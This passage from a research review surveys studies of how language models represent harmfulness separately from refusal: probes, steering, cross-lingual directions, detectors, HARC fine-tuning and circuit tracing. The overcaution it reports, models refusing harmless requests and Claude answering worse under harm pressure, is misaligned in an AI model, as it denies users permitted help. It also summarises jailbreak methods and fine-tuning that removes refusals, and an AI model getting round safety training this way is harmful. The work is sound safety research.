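Π = AUROC of A's score for A's refusals + AUROC of B's score for B's refusals − 1

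Suppose the two models have identical harm scores, and A's scores predict A's refusals with an AUROC of 0.7. B refuses exactly the prompts in this set that A answers, so B's AUROC must be 0.3 and Π is zero. The median Π was 0.04 for Latent Guard's score at the last token of the instruction, and about 0.45 for a score based on each model's own probability of starting its reply with a refusal. The models therefore largely share the harm score at the end of the instruction, even where their decisions differ.

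The common part could still reflect the prompts' wording, which is the same for every model. Mishra and colleagues trained several detectors on the same 4,000 prompts and tested them on reworded requests whose surface wording suggested the wrong label. A linear probe on the models' activations had a median AUROC of 0.809. Classifiers that used only a general-purpose numerical summary of each prompt's text, and no activations, scored 0.794 and 0.811. A word-count classifier scored 0.75, and Latent Guard scored 0.65.

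The one clear exception was harmful requests that came with persuasive justifications. On these, the probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of the comparable text-only classifier, and the probe was clearly ahead in all 15 models. The activations may therefore contain information about harm that the simpler text summary lacks, at least for requests of this kind.

Models may also agree because their directions track a text's grammar more than its harm. In an informal forum experiment on nine models, the largest of them Llama 3.1 8B, the author extracted a direction from pairs of reply openings such as "I can't" and "Of course", and used it to rank 100 harmful requests. Each model's ranking closely matched the consensus of the other eight, with an average AUROC of 0.963, even for models that hardly ever refuse. The author then scored 80 sentences that varied in both harm and grammar, such as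 commands to write about making bombs or candles and plain statements about each. Grammar affected the scores about eight times as much as harm did, and in most of the matched sets the harmless sentence scored higher than the harmful one. The author thinks the direction measures how much a text resembles an ordinary instruction.

That explanation fits the scores, but the test favoured grammar because it averaged activations over all the tokens in a sentence. Turning a command into a statement changes most of the words, so it affects that average more than replacing "bomb" with "candle" does. The direction also came from replies, not from harmful and harmless texts, so the findings may apply more to the style of refusals than to harm directions in general. The experiment does show that nine models can agree closely on a score that has little to do with harm.

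### The same direction in several languages

Agreement between harm directions is more impressive across languages than across models that read the same English text, because translation changes nearly every word of a prompt. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model built for English and the major Indian languages. They took 100 malicious prompts, each paired with a matched harmless prompt, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, and extracted a harm direction in each language.

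At layer 11 of 19, the English harm direction had an average cosine of 0.90 with the Indic ones, which had a cosine of 0.95 with one another. The language was also hardest to identify from the activations at this layer. A probe identified it correctly 99.6 per cent of the time at layer 1, 40 per cent at layer 11 and 96 per cent at layer 18. Guessing would be correct 17 per cent of the time.

The direction also affected the model's behaviour. Kompella and Mahajan chose Indic-language prompts that the model had answered, and added the harm direction at every step while it generated a new reply. The model now refused 65 per cent of the malicious prompts and 4 per cent of the harmless ones. With a random direction of the same length, it refused about 13 per cent of the time.

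A cosine of 0.9 rules out the idea that the direction mostly tracks English spelling, a particular script or a list of English words. The matched twins also make it less likely that the direction merely separates two sources of prompts. It doesn't rule out a cue that survives translation. In the earlier notation, let g be a vector for the language of the prompt:

h = g + y·a + c·b + noise

Both groups contain g, so it cancels when we subtract the averages, and the direction is again a + (p₁ − p₀)b. A faithful translation keeps the cue in the same prompts, so p₁ and p₀ don't change. If the model represents the cue in the same way in every language, the directions will have a cosine of 1 even if a is zero and the model has no harm vector. For example, if the model represents the English and Hindi words for "weapon" in the same way, a direction for the topic of weapons would agree across the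 two languages just as well as a direction for harm.

Sarvam-30B may also work partly in English whatever the language of the prompt. When it reasoned about prompts in Indic languages, 90 to 95 per cent of the characters it produced were in the basic Latin set that English uses. By layer 9, a method that converts activations into likely next words found English terms such as "unfortunately" and "harmful". If the model converts a Hindi request into something close to English before judging it, the agreement between languages reflects that conversion and is little independent evidence for a concept of harm. The agreement would still be useful for monitoring, because a developer could extract the direction once and apply it in all six languages.

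### Languages with less training text

Agreement is less certain for languages that appear rarely in training data. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9 per cent of harmful prompts in widely used languages such as English and Japanese, but only 43.9 per cent in languages such as Khmer and Yoruba. A harm direction extracted from the widely used languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the others, usually with an AUROC above 0.85. Prompts in those other languages scored lower overall, so a threshold set on the widely used languages could miss many harmful ones. Adjusting the threshold with one or two labelled examples each of harmful and harmless prompts often improved it. Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models often represent the harm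 but do not refuse the prompt.

Balani and Panda (2026) argue in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* that this conclusion depends on using harmless prompts that look nothing like the harmful ones. They trained probes on English prompts and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. One probe distinguished AdvBench from Alpaca, and another distinguished the harmful and harmless prompts in XSTest, which resemble each other. (The paper at one point describes both halves of XSTest as safe, but the numbers it gives match XSTest's 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts.) The table gives AUROC in Qwen2.5-7B for some of the languages.

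| Language | Unrelated harmless prompts | Similar harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

A second model, Aya Expanse, showed much the same pattern. The result for unrelated prompts therefore poorly predicts whether a fine distinction between harmful and harmless requests carries over to Telugu or Amharic. The distinction carries over well to French and fairly well to Hindi, which makes the agreement in Sarvam-30B more believable for the languages its developers focused on.

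Mistranslation could explain some of the drop. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. The match was about equally good for Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese, but AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, compared with 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese, so poor translation probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. But the similar prompts often depend on a double meaning, such as killing a computer process, and a literal translation might describe an actual killing. The same software translated in both directions, so it could restore the English word and hide the mistake.

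The harm direction itself may differ between languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) compared harm directions in English, Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models, most cosine similarities with the English direction were close to zero or negative, and the highest was 0.46, for Swahili in Llama. Within each African language, literal translations and culturally adapted versions of the harmful prompts gave nearly identical directions. This similarity is partly a result of the method, because both directions use the same harmless prompts as a baseline.

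These results are hard to reconcile with the other two studies, which also included Amharic and Swahili in Qwen2.5. If the Swahili direction is perpendicular to the English one, harmful and harmless Swahili prompts have the same average score on the English direction, so the score shouldn't separate them well. The prompts may explain the conflict. Balani and Panda machine-translated one set of English prompts, so many of the differences between AdvBench and Alpaca would have remained in every language. Oppong and colleagues had native speakers correct the translations, which may have removed some of these shared differences or introduced new ones specific to each language.

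SAE features for harm are less similar across languages than whole directions are. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.49 for the most similar pair of languages in Gemma's middle layers, German and Russian. This may be consistent with the 0.9 in Sarvam-30B, because an SAE can split one concept into separate features for different languages, as the English "living room" feature suggests. Researchers could check whether the shared direction measures harm by testing the English direction on harmful requests and similar harmless ones written by native speakers of each language.

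## Steering experiments that separate harmfulness from refusal

Chat models refuse most of the requests that researchers label harmful. A direction representing harmfulness and a direction representing refusal would therefore separate harmful from harmless requests in the usual datasets about equally well. Matching the wording of harmful and harmless prompts doesn't help, because the model also tends to refuse the harmful prompt in each pair. In 2024, researchers found that refusal in many open chat models depends largely on a single direction, and others later used that direction to measure harmfulness. But models sometimes refuse harmless requests and comply with harmful ones, and researchers can use these mistakes to tell harmfulness and refusal apart.

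### Reading the prompt at two tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied such mistakes in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They read activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt. The second comes slightly later because chat software adds a few formatting tokens to mark the end of the user's turn. Attention can carry information from the whole instruction to either token, but the researchers had noticed that refusal depends on the formatting tokens, which suggested that the model forms its decision there.

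At each token they first found the centre of two groups in which the model behaved as intended: harmful instructions it refused and harmless ones it accepted. They then checked which centre the mistakes were closer to. One version of the measure is

s = cos(h, centre of refused harmful) − cos(h, centre of accepted harmless)

A positive s means that the activation h is closer to the refused harmful instructions. All the instructions were plain requests, with no jailbreaks.

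| Mistake | Closer group at the end of the instruction | Closer group at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model complied | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

The mistakes therefore clustered by harmfulness at the first token and by the model's behaviour at the second. Zhao and colleagues also tried the other formatting tokens and a few earlier ones. Both kinds of mistake clustered by harmfulness in all the models only at the last token of the instruction.

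The results in both columns have other explanations. Harmful requests that the model answered have much the same vocabulary and topics as the ones it refused, so the first column could reflect wording. It could even reflect final punctuation, as the harm score did in most of the models that Chang and colleagues studied. They also compared pairs of models to see whether the one with the higher harm score on a jailbreak was more likely to refuse it. The correlation never exceeded 0.14 in absolute value, compared with about 0.58 for the refusal direction in later layers. We would expect such weak correlations if harmfulness and refusal are separate, but also if the harm score mostly measures punctuation.

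The second column might reflect a revised judgment of harm at the later token. If so, the model would comply with some harmful requests because it had misclassified them as harmless. Zhao and colleagues raised this possibility and ran steering experiments to test it.

### Asking whether a request could cause harm

They computed the difference in means at each token, which gave a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two is only about 0.1. Adding either direction to a harmless request made the models refuse it, so counting refusals can't show whether the directions do different things. A model might refuse to explain how to bake a cake because steering made it represent the request as dangerous, or because steering made the words "Sorry, I cannot" more likely.

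The reply-inversion test separates these two cases. The prompt tells the model what the user wants and asks, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. Recognising harm now calls for a word that normally opens a helpful reply, while "No" is closer to a refusal. If a direction raises the perceived harm, it should produce "Certainly". If it only pushes the model towards refusing, it should produce "No". Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

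| Request | Without steering | Steering with harmfulness | Steering with refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No (direction added) |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No (direction added) |

The bottom right entry is the most informative. With the refusal direction added, the model denied that a request to make a bomb could cause harm. If that direction made requests seem more harmful, adding it should have strengthened the answer "Certainly". Adding the harmfulness direction to ordinary requests produces refusals, so it can't simply push the model towards agreement.

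In a forum discussion of the paper, a commenter objected to the name "refusal direction". The plots for this test label the share of "No" answers as the refusal rate, but a model that says "No" has answered the question rather than declined to answer it. The commenter thought this might undermine the claim that the direction controls refusal. Zhao replied that the name describes the direction's effect, which is to make the model output whichever words express refusal in the context. Without the instruction to choose between "Certainly" and "No", Zhao expects the model to sometimes decline and sometimes answer something like "No".

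Accepting this reply means conceding that the refusal direction may represent something shallower than a decision to decline. The objection only slightly weakens the argument for a separate harmfulness direction, because that argument depends on the model switching to "Certainly".

The result has been harder to reproduce in other models. Reblitz-Richardson steered a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model along a harm direction and flipped 33 per cent of its replies. Steering an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model flipped 23 per cent at first. But in a second run, which compared the harm direction with random directions of the same length, steering along the harm direction flipped none of Llama's replies and pushed them slightly towards "safe". This failure suggests that the effect depends on the model and the steering strength, but it doesn't refute the original finding.

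### What a changed answer proves

Successful steering shows that adding a vector can change the output, at least at the layer, strength and prompts tested. The reply-inversion test also shows that the change is more than a push towards refusal. Neither result shows that the vector represents harm, because the difference in means can contain other cues as well as harm, and steering adds all of them at once. Suppose the direction contained only the topic of weapons. After steering, later layers might process the cake request as a request about cakes and weapons, so "Certainly" would be a sensible answer and the model would also be more likely to refuse. A pure topic direction could therefore pass both of Zhao and colleagues' tests.

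The direction from Karlekar and colleagues steered refusal well but misclassified most prompts, which shows that a direction can steer behavior without classifying prompts accurately. This is also a reason for caution about the steering results for moral-foundation vectors, although the second questionnaire in that study ruled out some simple explanations.

The wording of the question can also mislead. *The Pain Axis* (2026) steered models along a direction for pain and had them choose between buttons, some of which would do damage, such as deleting the user's photos. These models chose the harmful buttons much more often than models steered along random directions. But the steered model named the harmful button both when asked which would be better to press and when asked separately which would be worse, so steering may have drawn attention to the harmful option without changing what the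 model preferred.

Researchers could run a similar control for reply inversion by asking the model whether the request is safe, with "Certainly" for safe and "No" for unsafe. A harmfulness direction should now push the model towards "No". If the model still answered "Certainly", the original result would reflect a push towards that word rather than a judgement of harm. Researchers could also ask the steered model whether the request mentions a weapon, breaks a law or is rude. If it answered yes to every question, the direction would be much broader than harm.

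Steering strength also matters, because adding a large multiple of a direction can move an activation to a place that no real prompt reaches. The model's response there may be weak evidence of how it normally works. A more convincing experiment would raise a harmless request's score only as far as the scores of harmful requests.

### Perpendicular directions can still interact

A cosine of 0.1 between harmfulness and refusal might seem to show that the model handles them independently. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, show why it doesn't. A simple example has one number for harm and another for refusal, on perpendicular axes. Suppose the next layer computes

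new refusal = old refusal + 2 × harm

A request that enters this layer with a harm value of 1 and a refusal value of 0 leaves it with a refusal value of 2. If a researcher sets the harm value to 0 before the layer, the refusal value stays at 0. Refusal here depends entirely on harm, even though the cosine between their directions is zero.

Wollschläger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter criterion, representational independence, under which intervening on one direction must leave the other unaffected across the layers. They searched for refusal directions by optimising a vector's effect on the model's replies, instead of averaging activations, and found several that satisfied this criterion. They also found whole cones in which every direction controls refusal. Such a cone contains every combination

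λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + …

of perpendicular vectors b₁, b₂ and so on with no negative coefficients, apart from zero itself. Two vectors that each control refusal won't necessarily do so in combination, so the researchers optimised the combinations as well as the individual vectors. "The" refusal direction is thus one of many. The same may be true of harmfulness, which would be another reason not to take a direction that steers well for the model's only representation of harm.

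The angle also depends on the layer. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured it throughout Llama 3.1 8B and found the harmfulness and refusal directions most similar around layer 12 and closest to perpendicular around layer 27. Researchers often look for harm in the middle layers, where it is hardest to distinguish from refusal in this model.

The choice of token matters at least as much. In GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.16 between the harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and the refusal direction at a later token. When both directions came from the end of the instruction, the cosine was 0.977, because the researcher built them from overlapping sets of prompts. A study that reads harm and refusal at the same token may well find the same direction for both.

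Other experiments test whether refusal uses the harm signal. In Sarvam-30B, Kompella and Mahajan compared the harm direction with the change in activations that accompanies refusal. The cosine similarity between them was at most 0.10 in absolute value at every layer. When they added the harm direction once, at layer 10, the effect faded before the output. Adding it at every step of the reply did produce refusals. So the harm signal can influence refusal in this model, but a brief increase isn't enough.

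Reblitz-Richardson tested whether refusal depends on harm by copying parts of the activations between matched requests. If it does, copying only the harm direction should carry over much of the difference in the model's tendency to refuse. In OLMo 3, this single direction carried over about 33 per cent of the effect on refusal. Sixteen directions for moral content carried over 24 per cent of the effect on refusal, but 66 per cent of the effect on moral judgment. Refusal in OLMo 3 therefore seems to depend on the harm signal and little other moral information, though with 42 pairs the gap between refusal and judgment is uncertain. In Llama 3.1, moral content carried over 85 per cent of the effect on refusal, compared with 59 per cent for the harm direction alone. What counts as harmful for refusal may therefore differ between model families.

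### Latent Guard and malicious fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues used their finding to build a detector called Latent Guard. It checks whether the activation at the end of an instruction is closer to the harmful or the harmless group, so it can flag a harmful request even when the model is about to answer it. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained to detect unsafe content, on three kinds of jailbreak and on both kinds of mistake described above. The two performed broadly comparably, but Latent Guard did especially well on harmless requests that the model wrongly refused and on harmful requests with persuasive arguments attached. On the persuasion prompts, Zhao and colleagues report 75 per cent accuracy for Latent Guard in Qwen2 and 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3.

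All the persuasion prompts are harmful, so accuracy here is the share that Latent Guard flags, and a detector that flagged everything would score 100 per cent. Latent Guard probably doesn't flag everything, because it also did well on harmless requests that were wrongly refused. But it did worse than a word-count classifier on Mishra and colleagues' reworded requests, so it isn't reliable on every kind of prompt.

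The harmfulness direction also varied between categories of risk, while the refusal direction was more consistent. Shah and colleagues, by contrast, had found almost identical directions across categories. If the harmfulness direction does vary by category, a detector built from the average direction could miss harm in the rarer categories.

Zhao and colleagues also tested models fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions. According to the abstract, the fine-tuning had minimal impact on the model's internal belief of harmfulness. Latent Guard therefore kept working on models that no longer refused. In the forum summary, the fine-tuned model still views harmful instructions "as harmless", which must be a slip, since it contradicts both the abstract and the summary's own point.

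This is useful to a developer because the harm detector can keep working after an attack disables refusal. It is weaker evidence that the detected signal represents harm. A stable concept of harm would survive this kind of fine-tuning, but so would a signal for vocabulary or punctuation, since a model can learn to accept harmful requests and still represent the words in them.

### Training harmfulness and refusal to act together

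If a model can recognise harm without refusing, a developer could try to connect recognition to refusal. HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), which Chua and colleagues at Microsoft and two Chinese universities published in July 2026, does this by fine-tuning.

Chua and colleagues first looked at how successful jailbreaks affect the two scores in Llama 3.1 8B. Role-play prompts that give the model an unrestricted persona lowered the refusal score but left the harmfulness score high, as Zhao and colleagues would predict. Requests that another AI had repeatedly reworded scored low on harmfulness but high on refusal, even though the model complied with them. CodeAttack, which disguises a request as a programming task, lowered both scores. So the harmfulness direction fails to detect the harm in some jailbreaks, and Latent Guard would presumably miss them. The reworded requests also show that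 a high refusal score before the reply doesn't guarantee a refusal.

Chua and colleagues then extracted a second pair of directions from the first 32 tokens of the model's replies. Even when a jailbreak had lowered the harmfulness score of the prompt, the score during the harmful reply was usually higher. They say that the model recognises harmful content as it writes it. That may be so, but they built the direction by subtracting harmless replies from harmful ones, so a high score could just mean that the jailbroken replies contain material similar to those harmful replies.

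For a harmful prompt, HARC adds a penalty:

penalty = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Here p_harm is the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction, p_ref is the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the prompt and the refusal direction, and m is the level that both should reach for harmful prompts. If m were 0.5, a harmful prompt with p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1 would receive a penalty of 0 + 0.4, which pushes training to raise its refusal score. For harmless prompts, the penalty applies to any score above zero. A similar penalty applies to the replies. Training also rewards explicit refusals of harmful prompts and penalises changes to the model's answers to harmless ones.

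The table compares HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The middle columns give the percentage of jailbreaks that succeeded, first averaged over four kinds and then for CodeAttack alone. The last column gives the percentage of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model refused.

| Model | All jailbreaks | CodeAttack | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 43.0 | 35.0 | 10.9 |
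| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7 | 45.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HARC | 9.2 | 29.0 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 63.2 | 41.7 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 25.7 | 50.5 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HARC | 13.3 | 34.0 | 2.6 |

HARC made the models safer without making them refuse more of these harmless prompts, and average scores on general tests hardly changed. It helped least against CodeAttack because, according to Chua and colleagues, HARC strengthens an existing harm signal and CodeAttack leaves little of it to strengthen. They also found that someone with access to the weights could undo the protection with about 160 harmful examples. They didn't test attacks designed to defeat HARC.

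The improvement doesn't establish that the harmfulness direction represents harm. Although the method's name refers to coupling, its penalty is the sum of two terms that each depend on only one score. The model learns to raise both scores on prompts labelled harmful and to keep both low on the rest. It might learn this equally well with an arbitrary direction in place of the harmfulness direction. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, HARC also penalises changes to harmless answers, which may account for some of the drop in needless refusals. Training one model with a random direction and everything else unchanged would show how much the harmfulness direction contributes.

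### Removing the weights that produce harmful replies

Harmfulness may also be separable from the ability to write harmful text. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, intervened on the model's weights, the fixed numbers it learns in training, instead of its activations. They collected harmful replies from jailbroken models and gave each weight W a score:

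I = W × (slope of the loss with respect to W)

The loss is low when the model assigns the harmful reply a high probability. Setting W to zero changes the loss by about −I. For example, if W is 0.5 and the slope is −0.2, then I is 0.5 × −0.2 = −0.1, so setting W to zero raises the loss by about 0.1 and makes the harmful reply less likely. The researchers set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary instructions.

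Removing about 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of the weights (40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model) sharply reduced harmful replies. The models kept most of their general ability, though they followed instructions somewhat less well. Removing random weights of similar size didn't have the same effect, and neither did removing the weights next in the ranking. More refusals alone don't explain the reduction, since a pruned model that couldn't refuse often wrote incoherent text in response to harmful requests.

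Pruning weights chosen from replies about one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced harmful replies about others, such as hate speech. The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain their risks. Orgad and colleagues conclude that generating harmful replies depends on a compact set of weights shared across types of harm, and that recognising and reasoning about harm doesn't depend on the same set. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful replies, so pruning evidently hadn't removed the knowledge behind them.

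This is good evidence that recognising harm and producing it are different abilities, but it doesn't locate the concept of harm. The shared weights may just help the model comply with requests that developers trained it to refuse. The separation was clearest in models with safety training, and pruned models also refused harmless questions about financial advice more often, a topic close to ones they had learned to refuse. Orgad and colleagues also point out that they have shown only that the weights are necessary; a model with only those weights doesn't work at all.

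### Whether it is right to harm one person to save many

Most of these experiments concern requests. A small hackathon project instead steered Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B on moral questions about instrumental harm, or harming someone to achieve a greater good. The models rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). People tend to answer near 4, while the models averaged between 2 and 3.

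The researchers picked SAE features that were active for words such as "moral" and strengthened or weakened them. Llama 3.3 was harder to steer than 3.1. When they steered a larger set of 59 features, its answers about instrumental harm changed less than its answers about whether to care equally for everyone. They took this as a sign that an aversion to causing harm is deeply ingrained in the model.

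Their next experiment gives reason to doubt that. They reversed the statements the model rated. For example, the statement that it is permissible to humiliate someone to protect countless innocents became the statement that it is necessary to put the innocents at risk rather than humiliate someone. A model with a firm aversion to instrumental harm should agree with the reversed statements, but on most questions Llama 3.3 appeared to accept instrumental harm. It also became easier to steer.

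A habit of disagreeing with stark statements would explain this. If the model answers 2 to both versions, its score for accepting instrumental harm is 2 on the original and 8 − 2 = 6 on the reversed one, without any change in its moral view. The features' labels also predicted their effects poorly. One feature labelled as fairness could change the answers substantially, while another with a similar label hardly changed them. To find out why, researchers would have to trace each feature's effects through the model to its answer.

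## Circuit studies of harm detection and moral judgment

Nobody has traced a complete circuit for ethical reasoning in a language model, so researchers can't yet isolate the part of one that represents harm. They have partly mapped how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from the words of a dangerous request to a refusal. Researchers studying moral judgment itself have mostly found activity that accompanies a verdict, and know much less about what produces the verdict.

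### How an attribution graph traces influence

Probing and steering usually work at one place in a model. To map a circuit, researchers also need to know where a signal came from and which later computations used it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced these connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, which show how the features active on one prompt influence one another and the next word.

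Single neurons are poorly suited to such a graph because many respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP layers using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once. Unlike an SAE, which reconstructs an activation, a transcoder reproduces what the MLP layers compute from it, so its features can represent steps in the computation. Because the imitation is imperfect, the researchers add error nodes for each prompt to supply whatever the features failed to reproduce. They also copy the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) from the original model and hold them fixed.

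Once attention is fixed, the influences on a feature add up:

input to feature t = Σ (activation of feature s × weight from s to t) + input from error nodes and from the tokens themselves

In an invented example, a "toxic gas" feature becomes active when its total input exceeds 6. It gets 4 from a bleach feature, 3 from an ammonia feature and 1 from error nodes, for a total of 8. Neither chemical feature would be enough without the other. In a graph, each contribution is an arrow. The researchers start from an output word, work backwards, discard the arrows that contribute little, and group similar features by hand.

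When Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph ran from Dallas features to Texas features to features that promote the word "Austin". Because the graph describes the imitation of Claude, Lindsey and colleagues then tested the path in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and replacing the Texas features with California ones changed the answer to Sacramento.

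The method gives the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published cases come from that quarter. Nobody can interpret the error nodes in the graphs. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, a graph also can't show why the model used information from one token when processing another. This limits the study of harm, where a later Anthropic study found that attention plays a large part. Other researchers also use the method. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) builds attribution graphs for models' replies to users with suicidal thoughts, keeping only the 10,000 most influential active features in each.

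### From particular dangers to a harmful request

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* examines Claude's refusal to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. Claude will advertise either chemical alone, so no single forbidden word explains the refusal, but a memorised link between the two words could. Claude usually begins a refusal with "I apologize", so the researchers built the graph backwards from the word "I".

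To see whether the same structure holds beyond one prompt, the researchers used the transcoder's weights to estimate how features influence one another in general. They started from a feature that responds to many kinds of harmful request and found that the features upstream of it represent particular dangers, such as backdoors in computer hacking. These upstream features respond mostly to text like that used in pretraining, even outside a conversation. The general feature typically responds when a user asks an assistant for something harmful or inappropriate. Features for refusal are downstream of it.

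Lindsey and colleagues also built graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts. Several dozen features consistently influenced Claude's refusals, and they fell loosely into several groups by meaning. This result is more consistent with the cones of refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found than with a single yes-or-no detector.

They suggest that a model learns many separate kinds of harm in pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects these to general harmful-request features that trigger refusal. One of their reasons is that feature dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. This is weak evidence, because a dictionary can miss a feature the model has if that feature rarely activates on the dictionary's training text, as Kissane and colleagues found with sparse autoencoders.

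Reblitz-Richardson provides better support from the checkpoints of OLMo 3. The directions for moral content were stable by the end of pretraining, and later training rotated them only once, by about 40 degrees. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of just 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the pretrained model, so later training must have created most of it. However, the comparison covers moral content in general, not the separate kinds of harm in the Anthropic proposal.

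If the proposal is right, a direction extracted from harmful requests probably tracks the general feature. The features for particular dangers do work outside conversations, but each covers a narrow topic, and the only link the map shows between them is that they all lead to refusal. A planner would need a feature that groups harms together because they hurt people. Lindsey and colleagues report no such feature, although their method could have missed one.

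Two studies of other models examine which components produce the refusal signal. According to *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026), MLP layers push towards refusal about equally on harmful and harmless prompts, while several attention heads (the parallel units that make up a layer's attention) push towards it only on harmful ones. So in that model, the part of the signal that depends on content comes mainly from attention. In OLMo 3, Reblitz-Richardson found this part spread over many heads. The leading head accounted for 11.7 per cent of the measured contribution and the top ten for 45 per cent, and it took 67 to reach 80 per cent. None of the top ten simply copied the harm signal forward.

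### Harm pressure

The most detailed account of harm detection is a short post by Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) in *Circuits Updates*. Anthropic asks readers to treat results in this series like preliminary findings shared at a lab meeting. The team wrote 129 two-choice questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When they put a statement before each question suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent, an effect they call harm pressure. The base model, which had no chat or safety training, answered every question correctly even with these statements added.

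Claude gave 62 correct answers out of 129 (48.1 per cent), about what guessing would give. If it had consistently withheld the right answer, it should have been wrong much more often. The model also still had information about which answer was right, since a feature that normally marks correct answers was more active on the correct answer than on the incorrect one in about 93 per cent of cases.

What changed was the attention. Claude has heads that normally select the correct answer and carry it forward. Each head compares a query, computed at the token where the model is choosing, with a key computed at each option. Both contain several features, so the score for an option is a sum over pairs:

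score = Σ (query feature × key feature × strength of their interaction)

Normally a query feature for "this needs a multiple-choice answer" combines with the key feature for "correct answer" and raises the correct option's attention score. Under harm pressure, the query also contains a feature that Goel and colleagues call "refuse and redirect". In ordinary conversations, this feature is active when the assistant notices harm in a request and offers something else. Here it interacts negatively with key features that respond to harmful phrases, which lowers the correct option's score. The interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random pairs of features. "Refuse and redirect" did not interact significantly with the correct-answer feature, so the option lost attention because it looked harmful.

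When the researchers suppressed "refuse and redirect" alone, accuracy rose to 93 per cent. Suppressing the harm-detection feature on the correct answer didn't consistently improve accuracy. Strengthening that feature on the incorrect answer raised accuracy to 81 per cent, but the researchers had to intervene in more and earlier layers.

A harm signal made of several parts would explain all three results. Suppose the usual interaction adds 2 to the correct answer's score, and four harm features each subtract 1 when they combine with the refusal feature. The incorrect answer's score starts at 0.

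| Change | Correct answer | Incorrect answer | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 − 4 = −2 | 0 | Incorrect |
| Refusal feature removed | 2 | 0 | Correct |
| One harm feature removed | 2 − 3 = −1 | 0 | Incorrect |
| Strong harm signal added to the incorrect answer | −2 | −3 | Correct |

The refusal feature is part of all four negative pairs, so removing it cancels them all, whereas removing one harm feature leaves the other three.

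Goel and colleagues suggest this kind of explanation themselves, in which the model may build up its assessment of harm over many layers before it reaches the refusal feature. They also found that error components, the parts of the activation that no feature accounts for, interact with "refuse and redirect" in ways they haven't fully characterised. Some of the harm signal may therefore have no feature to represent it.

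The harm-detection feature is therefore probably only part of what the model uses to detect harm. A difference in means at the same place could capture more, because it doesn't depend on the feature dictionary and would include whatever the error components contain. It would also pick up the usual correlated features. The refusal side of the circuit is much easier to isolate, but it covers more than harm. For example, "refuse and redirect" interacts in a similar way with a feature for users listing medical symptoms, where the model declines to diagnose them and recommends a doctor.

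The accuracy of the name "harm detection" also needs testing. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined SAE features that earlier selection methods would label as reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45 to 90 per cent of these features activated when the researchers inserted a few associated words into text without reasoning. Features that respond to harmful phrases may activate just as easily. Putting words such as "poison" into harmless answer options would show how much of harm pressure depends on meaning.

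### A model trained only on dilemmas

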